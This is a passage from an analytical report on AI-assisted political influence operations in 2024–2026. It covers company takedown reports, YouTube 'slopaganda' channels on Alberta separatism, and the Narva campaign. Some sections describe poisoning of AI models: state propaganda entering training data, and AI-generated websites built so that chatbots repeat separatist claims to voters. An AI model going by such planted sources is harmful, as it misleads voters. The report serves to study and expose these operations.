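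Evidence is mixed on whether models' answers about ordinary left–right politics change with the language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. Between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed when the language changed. The broad pattern held with new translations, but wording and the choice of questionnaire changed the size of particular shifts and sometimes their direction. They also report a contrary result from Weeber and colleagues, who gave six models 239 statements from voting advice websites in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. The differences seem to be largest where the speakers of two languages are on opposing sides of a dispute, and smallest where they argue about taxes or the environment in much the same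 terms.

These differences are probably too small to matter for one person asking one question. None of these studies measured users' beliefs, but even the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues built barely moved opinion, and an unintended slant is likely to do less. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, which Chupilkin cites, found that 10 per cent of people had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. Over years and across a whole language group, small differences could add up to two accounts of the same dispute. Levy Yeyati and colleagues add that people cannot complain about an answer they never see. In a country with many bilinguals, some people would see both answers, as people in Brussels can by asking in two languages.

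The lean may not always be accidental. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda enters models' training data, and cites research that found Chinese state media there and showed that further training on it changes a model's answers. He did not trace any statement on Ukraine back to its source. If he is right, smaller languages are more exposed, because a thousand planted articles would make up a far larger share of the available text in Luxembourgish than in English. The articles would not need to convince native speakers, because their first use would be as training data.

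## What takedown reports show about covert operations

Most evidence about who uses language models for covert political messaging comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes an influence operation it has removed from its service. OpenAI has published these reports since 2024, and Anthropic, Google and Meta also publish them. The reports show real operators trying to exploit real divides, which the experiments cannot do, but each company can describe only the operations it caught.

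### How investigators find and rate an operation

An operator can pose as a Scottish woman on X while typing instructions to a chatbot in Persian. Investigators at an AI company can read those prompts, see when the operator works, and notice when somebody uses a VPN to get around a ban on their country. They also search the web for sentences the model wrote. An exact match links the chatbot account to the social media accounts that posted the text. Other companies also pass on leads, as Meta did in one case described in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

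Operators also reveal themselves by using the chatbot for office work. In an operation that OpenAI named Sneer Review, which probably originated in China, the people generating comments also had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. The activity investigators found online closely matched that description.

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate how far each operation spread. Ben Nimmo set out the scale in a 2020 Brookings paper, *The Breakout Scale*, while working at Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks. He later joined OpenAI and is the first named author of its June 2025 report.

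| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other public figures take it up |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

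The scale lets outsiders compare operations without measuring changes in anyone's behaviour, as Brookings explains in its introduction to an interview with Nimmo. This makes it practical, but a high rating doesn't mean that anybody changed their mind, and a low one doesn't rule out a change in how important an issue seemed to the few who saw the posts. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done otherwise, and treats platform metrics as a step towards that assessment.

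### Three causes, two languages and no likes

STORM-2035 is the clearest published example of a covert operation that divided its audience by identity. OpenAI first banned the accounts behind it, which were probably linked to Iran, in August 2024. The operators were then producing material for X, Instagram and several websites. They later returned, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes their second attempt.

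The operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian and asked for short comments in English or Spanish, usually a dozen at a time. They posted the comments only on X, from accounts posing as residents of the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Venezuela. Many profile pictures showed young women whose phones hid their faces, and some pictures seem to have come from Pinterest.

The operators kept the causes apart more carefully than in 2024. Comments on Latino rights in the United States were in Spanish and criticised the Trump administration. Comments supporting Scottish independence and Irish reunification were in English and attacked the British government or called for the "expulsion" of the British. Comments on Venezuela and Cuba were in Spanish, and those on Palestinian rights were in both languages. All of these causes set a group against a government that Iran also opposes.

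The separation wasn't complete. An account that usually wrote in English about Scotland once posted in Spanish about Israeli air strikes on tents in Gaza. OpenAI suspects the post was a mistake. Accounts posing as Latinos also praised Iran's military strength and claimed that it had forced Washington to negotiate. A reader who believed the poster was a Latina worried about immigration policy might well have wondered why she was writing about Iran.

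A typical post had between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or replies. Twelve posts at the upper figure would have collected about 4,200 views. OpenAI found no real users passing the comments on and rated the operation Category 1. The accounts were probably a bigger problem than the writing, because they followed far more people than followed them and posted nothing except the operation's comments.

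STORM-2035 tailored more crudely than many warnings about AI suggest. Each group got a different cause, and no group got several versions of the same argument by age, region or religion. The Scottish posts were in English, the language that nearly all Scots use, so they could not signal membership as Isan does in Thailand. (Outsiders encouraging separatism reappeared as a theme in 2026, in Alberta and in the Estonian city of Narva.)

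### Operators who argued with themselves

The China-based operators of Uncle Spam wrote for both sides of American disputes. They generated comments for and against tariffs, often in the same session, and posted them on X and Bluesky. OpenAI concluded that they wanted to exploit existing divisions, not to promote one position. The Internet Research Agency organised rival protests in Houston in 2016 for apparently similar reasons.

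The operators also invented American military veterans who criticised the Trump administration, and used ChatGPT to make logos for them. They asked it for code to collect user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, then for help inferring people's characteristics and affiliations from the data. Microtargeting would need that information, but OpenAI could only guess at the purpose. Most of the posts on X got few or no likes, and OpenAI rated the operation Category 2.

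One part of Sneer Review concerned an identity divide. Its operators smeared Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist from the Baloch minority who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. They posted a false video about her on TikTok and generated 220 comments for it in English and Urdu. The video displayed 199 comments, so most of the apparent public reaction was probably their own. Some of the personas were implausible, such as an account with a Korean name that commented in Urdu.

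Domestic operators appear in these reports too. OpenAI traced an operation it named High Five to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. The company used ChatGPT to suggest themes and write comments of up to ten words in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The comments praised President Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. The company posted several hundred of them under one news report on Facebook, which drew 23,000 comments in all. Most of the company's comments got no response, even though it wrote in the audience's language and knew its politics, and OpenAI rated the operation Category 2.

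### The same batch of tweets, 57 views and 150,000

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case close to a controlled comparison. An operator linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views, and the account that posted it had 827 followers.

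OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI. All the tweets came from the same prompt, so differences in writing are an unlikely explanation, though six tweets are a very small sample. The comparison supports the sceptics' claim that finding an audience is harder than producing text. KQED reported that Nimmo had made the same point in 2024, saying that AI gives operators more volume and better translations but does not solve distribution.

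Two other operations in the February report reached the low end of Category 4 by getting articles into real news outlets. One placed articles on regional sites in Argentina, and the other on African news sites, many under the name of an invented academic with a doctorate from Bergen. Both operations did poorly on social media.

### Immigrant personas with an audience of one

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described operators who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. Through these personas, they tried to encourage a former Chinese police officer who lives in the United States and runs a YouTube channel to talk about American policy failures.

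This use of identity differs from a post aimed at a whole community. If a popular speaker came to believe that his fellow immigrants wanted him to criticise America, his own channel would spread the criticism. OpenAI called the tactic apparently new. It rated the operation Category 1 because most of the public posts got little or no response, but that rating could not measure an attempt to influence one man. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, makes the related criticism that the scale works better for operations that seek to go viral than for others.

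OpenAI also had a stake in this case, because the operators were campaigning against the data centres that AI companies need. The same report describes a separate group of operators, also probably in China, who attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI thinks this second group was probably connected to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The technical evidence may be sound, but a company's report on its own critics deserves more scrutiny than its report on a dispute in which it has no stake, such as one between Scots.

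### The front organisations of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had spread much further. OpenAI rated the Russian one Category 5 and the Iranian one Category 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) called them the first high-impact campaigns the company had reported, although OpenAI had rated two operations at the low end of Category 4 in February.

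The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented director named Mia Clark. They recruited local researchers, who wrote most of what the centre published and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also produced fake leaks, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. In Ecuador they spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, a fake recording featured a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply, which the government denied.

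The operators' most effective use of an identity divide centered on Stepan Bandera, whom many Ukrainian nationalists admire but many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles during the Second World War. In internal reports, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Bandera. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

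According to NPR, OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found because of the politician's response. That response does not show that Polish voters became more hostile to Ukrainians, and the politician may have needed little encouragement. Tailored text also played little part in the episode. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and less often to create fakes. In some of those reports, they took credit for events they had not caused.

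The Iranian operators made more use of the model's writing. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles about the US–Iran war in roughly a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The English and Persian comments they generated for social media attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier such an operation would have struggled to write English that real outlets would publish.

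Linvill's point limits the sceptics' argument, because editors chose these articles partly for how they read, so better writing helped get them distributed. The same could happen in a smaller language whose news sites have few staff and need copy. OpenAI itself said that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

### Moldova in two languages

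Moldova's official language is Romanian, but many Moldovans mainly use Russian. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, the local branch of a Russian state news service, used Anthropic's model Claude to turn Romanian-language news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. Sputnik Moldova and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti published them, according to Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026). The work included spreading fabricated and defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu, whose party kept its majority in the election.

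Colun (2026), in *Un fost redactor-șef al Sputnik Moldova ar fi folosit inteligența artificială*, adds that the source material came from Romania as well as Moldova. Russian speakers who didn't follow the Romanian-language press would therefore have seen the politics it covered through an editor who chose what to translate, while Romanian speakers could read the originals. The two groups got different accounts of the same country, as much because of what the editor selected as because of how he phrased it.

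The evidence covers translation only from Romanian into Russian. It does not show an operator sending contrary appeals to Romanian and Russian speakers, as party B would in the invented election. But it weakens the hopeful argument that cheap translation lets each side find out what politicians tell the other, because a hostile editor controlled the translations that reached Russian speakers in Moldova.

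A Russian-linked operation also produced content about Moldova from outside the country. In August 2025, the Rybar-linked operator gave ChatGPT an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for comments about it. Three Telegram channels posted three of the comments, each with a link to the article, which was on a site that open-source researchers have connected to Rybar.

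Sandu told Finnish television that Russian propaganda exploits the divisions a society already has, and that AI makes it easier to spread falsehoods that appeal to people's fears, according to InternetUA's *Президентка Молдови Санду заявила про AI в російській пропаганді* (2026). She was a target of the campaign, so her testimony is informed but not neutral. The Moldovan and Romanian press reports on the Claude case are not separate confirmation, because they relay the report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, as Filip's *Anthropic* (2026) explains. The case is easier to check than anonymous posts on X, because two named outlets published the articles and anyone can compare them with the originals.

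### What the operators used AI for

| Case | Divide or dispute | Languages | Use of AI | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035 | Latino rights, Scottish independence, Irish reunification | Spanish, English | Short comments | 150–350 views, no likes; Category 1 |
| Uncle Spam | Both sides on tariffs; veterans against the government | English | Comments, logos, code to collect profiles | Few or no likes on most posts; Category 2 |
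| Sneer Review | A Baloch activist, Taiwan, US foreign aid | English, Chinese, Urdu | Comments, a staff review | 25,000 TikTok likes, perhaps fake; Category 3 at most |
| High Five | Supporters of Marcos and Duterte | English, Taglish | Themes, comments, sales pitches | No response to most comments; Category 2 |
| Rybar-linked accounts | Ukraine and the West, Moldova | Russian, English, Spanish | Posts, translations, campaign plans | 57 to 150,000 views from one batch; Category 3 |
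| Invented Chinese immigrants | Immigrants' view of the United States | English, Chinese | Comments, images, work reports | Little or no response; Category 1 |
| Russian front, October 2026 | Ukraine's reputation, Polish–Ukrainian history | Prompts in Russian, for Latin America | Mostly internal reports, some fake leaks | Official denials, a politician's response; Category 5 |
| Iranian front, October 2026 | US–Iran war | English, Persian | Articles, pitches, comments | Almost 100 articles; Category 4 |
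| Former Sputnik Moldova editor | Romanian and Russian speakers | Romanian into Russian | Turning news, polls and posts into articles | Published by two Russian state outlets |

Operators used models most often for short comments, translation and paperwork. The people who reached the largest audiences already had followers or a publisher, or fooled real institutions. None of these operations produced anything like the 120 versions that a model could write for the invented election.

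The political operations in the table also kept to large languages, though they could probably have produced text in smaller ones. The same June 2025 report describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages into languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The scammers had a direct incentive to do this because each victim paid them. Propagandists may have seen less to gain from small audiences, or investigators may have missed operations aimed at them.

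### What the reports leave out

A company sees only what happens on its own service, and operators often use several. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain, and OpenAI could not identify the tools used to make some of the campaign's videos. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to people whom OpenAI had banned the year before. Adding together different companies' cases can therefore count the same group twice.

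Companies also cannot monitor models that operators run on their own computers. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan was to include complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from this user described several hundred staff across China and experiments with open-weight Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of that work only because the user wanted help editing the reports.

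The reports also overrepresent careless operators. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company catches and publishes half of 80 careless operations and a tenth of 20 careful ones. Careful operations would make up 2 of the 42 published cases, or about 5 per cent, although they are 20 per cent of all operations. There is also a bias the other way, because a campaign that reaches millions is more likely to attract journalists and platform investigators. Nobody can calculate from takedown reports how common AI-assisted operations are or what share of them succeed.

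Domestic politics is mostly missing from takedown reports because parties can post divisive material openly. The Assam BJP, for example, posted its video under its own name, so there was no covert operation to take down. Counting these reports would make foreign governments look like the main users of AI for divisive messages even if domestic parties produced far more of them.

Estimates of reach can be too high as well as too low. OpenAI originally put the Stop News operation in Category 3 because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2.

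### Whether low reach means failure

There is a strong case that the operations that depended on fake accounts failed. Even the agency's own records show little engagement. The Chinese user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments. Videos attacking Takaichi had single-digit view counts. The 2016 Russian operation put posts into the feeds of some 32 million Americans without a detectable effect on their opinions, so a few hundred views are very unlikely to have more effect. Staff who can have a chatbot write up their achievements may keep a useless operation going for years, because their superiors see the reports but not the view counts.

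A low success rate matters less when posts are cheap, though. At the 20 cents a post estimated earlier for a person checking a model's drafts, 50,000 posts would cost $10,000, or about $67 for each one that passed 300 shares or comments. That would be a good price if the responses came from real people. But the same user reported 300 operators in a single province, and with that many staff, most of the money goes to wages however cheap the text is.

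Operators may also be building infrastructure for later use. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel with famous names on its website and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Typical posts about it got few views, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category 3. Yet OpenAI thought the infrastructure mattered more than the audience, because the operators could expand it over time. This is a reasonable warning about one institute, but the same argument could be made about any failed campaign. It needs evidence that operators return to such assets and find an audience. STORM-2035's operators returned after their first ban, and their new posts still got no likes.

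Finally, some operators don't want a wide audience. In reports, the Chinese user described flooding dissidents' posts with abuse, impersonating them and filing false complaints to get their accounts suspended, and claimed that some had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, and three of the targeted accounts were still active in late November 2025. Such a campaign succeeds if the target stops speaking, and a post that only the target sees can be enough. The same applies to campaigns against minority politicians and journalists, who may be easier to silence than a whole community is to persuade.

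## The separatist campaigns in Alberta and Narva in 2026

AI companies can report only on what passes through their own services. In 2026, academics and journalists instead started with suspicious posts and traced two separatist campaigns, one for Alberta, an oil-rich province of Canada, and one for Narva, a mainly Russian-speaking city in Estonia. The Alberta campaign relied heavily on AI and collected tens of millions of views. The Narva campaign had a few dozen subscribers but made headlines across Europe.

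Most Albertans speak English, like most other Canadians, so their dispute with the federal government is regional. Separatists complain mainly about money and political power. No party with elected members campaigned for leaving Canada, but separation divided supporters of the governing United Conservative Party, which makes it a wedge issue. In May 2026, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation*, the party's voters favoured starting the legal process for a binding vote on separation by 64 per cent to 30. Nearly all supporters of the opposition New Democrats wanted to stay.

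### Twenty YouTube channels

*Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026), an April report for the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, started from one YouTube channel, Canadian Reporter, which the Canadian Press news agency had already exposed. The researchers searched YouTube for the titles of all its videos, found more than 1,000 channels, and compared their titles with Canadian Reporter's, character by character. Thirty-five channels used almost the same wording. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 20, dropping any that might be genuine or that mostly covered other subjects.

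From May 2025 to early April 2026, the 20 channels received nearly 40 million views on 4,474 videos, an average of about 8,900 per video. Canadian Reporter had more than 15 million of those views. The search started from copied titles, so it could have missed more careful operators working on the same subject.

Some channels used AI voices, a few used AI-generated presenters, and five used real people. Thumbnails often showed deepfakes of Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, or Prime Minister Mark Carney in front of maps that placed western Canada inside the United States. The researchers suspect that the owners hired people because YouTube tightened its rules on inauthentic content in July 2025. That month, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, DFRLab, reported in *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) that YouTube had suspended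 most of an earlier batch of such channels.

Apparently nobody checked the scripts that people read aloud, whereas in the human-machine teams that CSET and Musser studied, a person checks what the model writes. One presenter called the Alberta Prosperity Project, the main separatist organisation, the "Atlanta prosperity project". Another mispronounced Regina, the capital of the neighbouring province, in a way Canadians don't. A voice said the word "cough" instead of coughing, and a script called a female politician "he". One narrator claimed to have spoken to people in three towns in British Columbia, but he was a voice actor in Pennsylvania.

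To compare the channels with genuine separatist ones, Ross and colleagues split the transcripts into one-minute segments and had a language model label each one. In videos that mentioned Alberta, 65 per cent of segments presented the province as unfairly treated, compared with 40 per cent on six genuine separatist channels. About 7 per cent favoured joining the United States, compared with 0.6 per cent on the genuine channels. One video, with 710,000 views, claimed that 65 per cent of Albertans supported separation or American statehood, but no published poll reported that figure.

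The researchers only spot-checked the model's labels, and a few mislabelled segments could substantially change a twelvefold difference that starts from 0.6 per cent. But the gap in grievance is large, and the direction is clear enough. A viewer who took these channels as representative of the movement would have thought it angrier than it was and much keener on becoming American.

### Who owned the channels

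Ross and colleagues found plenty of evidence that the channels were connected, but could not establish who ran the network or why. Four human presenters gave almost the same introduction, the channels shared more than 25,000 segments of news footage, and some accounts commented on up to 13 channels, often within minutes of a new video. The researchers thought the operators might simply have used separatism to get clicks, but the exaggerated material on joining the United States made political influence a plausible motive too.

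Reporters at the Canadian broadcaster CBC then found that at least three channels had Dutch connections. According to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions* (2026), one presenter was a voice actor in Calgary who had recorded a script about separatism as an audition and heard nothing more until it appeared on YouTube. Three other presenters were Americans, including a former professional golfer in Indiana who said he hadn't known what he was part of. CBC's reporter saw no sign of a government behind the channels and thought the owners wanted money.

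Dutch News' *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) linked three Dutch nationals to an online course that teaches people to earn money from anonymous YouTube channels. One admitted involvement to the Dutch broadcaster BNR, and the other two denied it. The course's organisers denied wanting to influence politics. YouTube closed 30 channels.

The owner who spoke to BNR said there was no coordinated network. The blog post *Dutch Broadcaster Confirms Identity of Someone Running an Alberta Separatist YouTube Channel* quotes his explanation that the channels looked alike because their owners copied one another. That would explain the similar titles and footage, and students of the same course would probably follow the same template anyway. Copying explains the fast-moving commenters less well, though they may just have been keen viewers.

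The blog post also used an online estimator to put Canadian Reporter's advertising income at $3,960 to $63,360 a year, or $0.25 to $4 per thousand views. At those rates, all 20 channels together would have earned $10,000 to $160,000, or about $2 to $36 a video. Two dollars would not pay an actor, so either the true rate was near the top of the range or a few successful videos covered the cost of the rest.

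Even the low figure sets these videos apart from the influence operations in takedown reports, whose operators have to pay for attention or do without it. YouTube found the videos' audience and paid the owners a share of the advertising revenue, so an owner could choose subjects for the money they bring in without caring about Alberta.

The enthusiasm for American statehood may also have a commercial explanation. Of the commenting accounts, 491 (under 1 per cent) mentioned where they lived, and most of those named a place in the United States. Americans might well enjoy hearing that Canadians long to join them. Ross and colleagues stress that this sample is tiny and unreliable, and only YouTube knows where the viewers were. Aengus Bridgman, a co-author of the report, told the Canadian Press, in a story carried by Lethbridge News Now, that he thought the main aim was to make money from clicks.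 The evidence favours his view for the channels with known owners, but the question is still open for the rest of the 20.

### The Albertans' own campaign

The same research group published a wider study, *Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026), on 10 September, five weeks before the vote. The researchers followed the debate on five platforms from January 2025 and found that 114 accounts had received about half of all the engagement. Of these, 66 argued for independence, 29 argued for staying in Canada, and the rest took no side. The independence accounts drew about 80 per cent of the engagement on relevant posts, and the pro-Canada accounts about 10 per cent.

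Part of that ratio reflects the number of accounts, since the independence side had 2.3 times as many. Each of its accounts also drew about 3.5 times as much engagement on average. On Facebook, though, the independence groups had more members but the typical pro-Canada group was more active.

Canadian accounts that posted about separation also got 1.7 times the engagement of those posting about other political topics, and the leading referendum influencers got 3.8 times. The Dutch owners were responding to the same demand for content about separation.

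Albertan separatists themselves used AI openly. The share of independence posts on X that carried AI-generated images grew 3.5-fold from January 2025, and nearly a third of the images shared in some Facebook groups were AI-generated. AI-generated anthems also circulated. According to Carleton University, an American made one of them, "Sovereign Steel", and separatists played it at a promotional event in 2025. When asked about the fake YouTube channels, a leader of the movement called the issue "overblown". The separatists' use of AI fits the view that domestic movements are the main users of AI in divisive politics, although this movement had no elected party behind it.

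### Websites for chatbots to read

On 4 September the news site Canada's National Observer reported on 23 AI-generated websites that promoted separation. Gilmore (2026), who worked with its reporter, explains in *A US-linked network of fake websites is promoting Alberta separatism* that the websites addressed farmers, young people, veterans, mothers and oil workers but were meant to be read by chatbots. A voter who asked ChatGPT about the referendum might then receive the websites' claims without seeing where they came from. Gilmore says it is unclear who was behind the websites. *Inside the Shadowy Information War Around Alberta’s Separation Referendum* (Prairies Exposed, 2026), from an anonymous blog hostile to the separatists, adds from the same investigation that the websites came from Florida and that some gave the wrong date for the vote.

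This is the closest any documented campaign in 2026 came to the tailoring people fear, with one cause rewritten for several occupations and stages of life. But the versions were meant for machines to read. A plausible reason is that a chatbot collecting sources may count a farmer, a mother and a veteran who agree with each other as independent sources.

Ross and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview gave unpredictable and conflicting answers about half the time when asked what would happen if Alberta left Canada. Tools this inconsistent may be easy to sway, but planted sites are only one possible cause of the contradictions, so it is unclear whether the sites influenced the answers.

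### How much of it was Russian

Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina, who also runs the monitoring firm Cipher AI, told CTV News in August that foreign interference in Alberta's separation debate was very clear. His team used AI to scan thousands of websites and social media, and attributed the vast majority of the influence attempts it found to Russian-linked sources (Kanygin, 2026, *Russian-linked actors stoking division in Alberta separation debate, research says*). The Russian attempts were mostly hidden, while Americans, including politicians and influencers, took sides in public. Premier Smith said the police and the intelligence service had briefed her, and that nothing had reached the level of a crime.

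DisinfoWatch, a Canadian group that monitors foreign disinformation, counted 67 articles about Alberta or a "51st state" in the Canadian section of Pravda, a Russian network of news sites, between 24 December 2025 and 25 April 2026. Ontario, which has about three times as many people, got 14 mentions.

Ross and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence in September of a covert, coordinated or disproportionate campaign by Russia or the United States. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because McQuinn's team measured which countries the foreign attempts came from, and Russia can account for most of them even if they make up a very small part of the debate. Sixty-seven articles in four months, about one every two days, establish Russian interest. But none of these counts measures readership, and an article on an obscure website may have hardly any Albertan readers.

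*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes another network that appeared during the campaign, made up of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts. They used the faces of real influencers, some of them Canadian, with AI voices and lip movements altered to match scripts that were often AI-written. From 7 August to early November, the accounts posted 3,201 videos about the trade war between Canada and the United States. The videos drew 22.1 million views, an average of about 6,900 each, which is not far below the average for the YouTube channels. The network was almost certainly run from outside North America.

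### The vote of 19 October

Voters chose between Alberta remaining a province of Canada and the provincial government beginning the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. Remaining won by 1,556,316 votes to 520,233, or 75 per cent to 25. Turnout on the question was 70.4 per cent, according to Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026), and Farrell's *Final numbers in* (2026) reports that this was the highest for a provincewide vote since at least 1975. The option to begin the referendum process won narrow majorities in two rural constituencies. About 518,000 people, a third of those who voted to remain, would have had to switch to reverse the result.

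The side with eight times the online engagement lost by three to one. Likes and shares measure how strongly people feel and how often they post, so a passionate quarter of the population can easily generate more of them than a contented three-quarters.

Polls also moved very little. The Angus Reid Institute found no statistically significant change in support for separation between May and August. Six firms asked the official question more than once between late May and the vote. From each firm's first poll to its last, the share who wanted to start the process went from 35 to 34 per cent at Angus Reid, from 24 to 21 at Leger and from 19 to 23 at Ipsos, and stayed the same at Pollara, Abacus Data and Research Co. The average change was zero. If the polls were random samples, these results would make a net shift of more than about 1.6 points unlikely. The Russian-linked attempts that McQuinn's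 team found in July and August and the first months of the deepfaked influencers fall within the polling period. The spread of AI images and the Pravda articles began earlier, so the polls could miss part of any effect they had.

These polls don't measure the effect of the YouTube channels, because YouTube had removed many of them by early May, before the first poll on the official question, so any effect would already have been in that poll's figures. The channels' 40 million views come to nearly 13 for each of Alberta's 3.1 million registered voters, but only 1.3 if a tenth of the views came from Alberta. A shift of 0.7 per cent of voters, like the one attributed to advertising earlier, would be about 14,500 votes in Alberta, too few for a poll to detect or to change the outcome.

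The videos may have mattered more at an earlier stage, since the channels were active while separatists were collecting signatures for a referendum. The separatists needed about 178,000 signatures and claimed more than 300,000, and officials later verified almost 223,000. Chatbots in the British experiments encouraged acts like signing a petition, mostly among people who already agreed. But nobody has shown that any signature came from a video. A court struck the petition down in May, and it was Smith who put the question on the ballot.

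In an August poll by Leger (2026), 30 per cent of Albertans said the independence debate had caused tension in their relationships, including 40 per cent of those aged 18 to 34. A debate about leaving the country would probably cause some of this tension even without the influence of YouTube.

### A people's republic with 60 subscribers

Narva is an Estonian city on the river border with Russia. In the Deutsche Welle article *Does the Estonian city of Narva really want to join Russia?*, Kisinevskij (2026) puts its population at about 52,000. Only about 2 per cent speak Estonian at home, and a third hold Russian passports. In July 1993 the city council held a referendum on autonomy, and by the local authorities' count 97 per cent voted in favour on a turnout of 54 per cent. Estonia's Supreme Court declared the vote illegal.

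In February 2026, pages for a "Narva People's Republic" appeared on Russian social media. The name echoed the "people's republics" that Russia backed in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Meduza's *Anonymous social media accounts are calling for the secession* describes a flag, a coat of arms and military memes, including a joke timetable for taking the city by morning and holding a concert in the evening. The accounts ran on Telegram, TikTok and the Russian network VK.

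On 11 March the Estonian anti-propaganda site Propastop published a report about the Narva campaign, whose Telegram channel then had 60 to 70 subscribers. Estonia's most-read news outlet picked up the story, the prime minister called the campaign a Russian information operation, and the German tabloid Bild quoted an Estonian intelligence source who thought it might prepare the ground for an invasion. By the time Meduza published its article, the channel had more than 800 subscribers. It later reached several thousand, according to *Unmasking the "Narva People's Republic"* (Roonemaa and Laine, 2026).

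The people running the channel used the attention to ask for donations. They said, "Unfortunately, we are not a Kremlin project." They also said they wanted autonomy or equal rights for Russian speakers without citizenship, and had never called for secession.

Estonia's Internal Security Service called the campaign a "simple and low-cost" information attack meant to undermine the unity of Estonian society, and warned that taking part could be a crime. The concern has a precedent in Ukraine, where Russia used supposed local republics to justify military force. Security services therefore need to pay attention before a separatist movement grows large.

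Indrek Kiisler, who heads radio news at the public broadcaster ERR, thought the press and the prime minister had made a mistake by spreading a fringe idea to tens of thousands of people. Propastop replied that the idea would have become public anyway, and that silence would have left people to encounter it without context. The subscriber counts support Kiisler's view. The channel had gathered a few dozen subscribers in its first weeks, and it had at least twelve times as many after the coverage. Some of the new subscribers must be journalists, officials and curious Russians, so even this growth is weak evidence of opinion in Narva.

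Journalists from the newspaper Postimees joined the group posing as supporters, and the administrators urged them to recruit others and hand out leaflets. The journalists concluded that the project was self-funded and badly executed. Laine, who got in by photographing a handwritten sign, traced it to Russian National Bolsheviks, a nationalist group that presents itself as an opposition force in Russia. He found no organic connection to the Russian state, "at least not yet". No resident had agreed to put up a poster, and his colleague Roonemaa calls the movement a "non-event" that Western media, politicians and analysts inflated.

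That attribution is persuasive but circumstantial. It relies on a shared slogan, an administrator's admission that his views resembled the National Bolsheviks', and a masked man in the campaign's pictures who resembles one of the group's officials. The security service described an attack on Estonian unity, which a handful of activists can carry out without orders from Moscow. Kiisler and Roonemaa's claims about the campaign's size are better supported.

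No account of the case documents any use of AI. Laine mentions an edited picture of the National Bolsheviks' founder in the republic's colours, which anyone could make with ordinary software. The campaign may have used an image generator for the memes and the flag, but it could have made them without one.

### Local knowledge and other people's audiences

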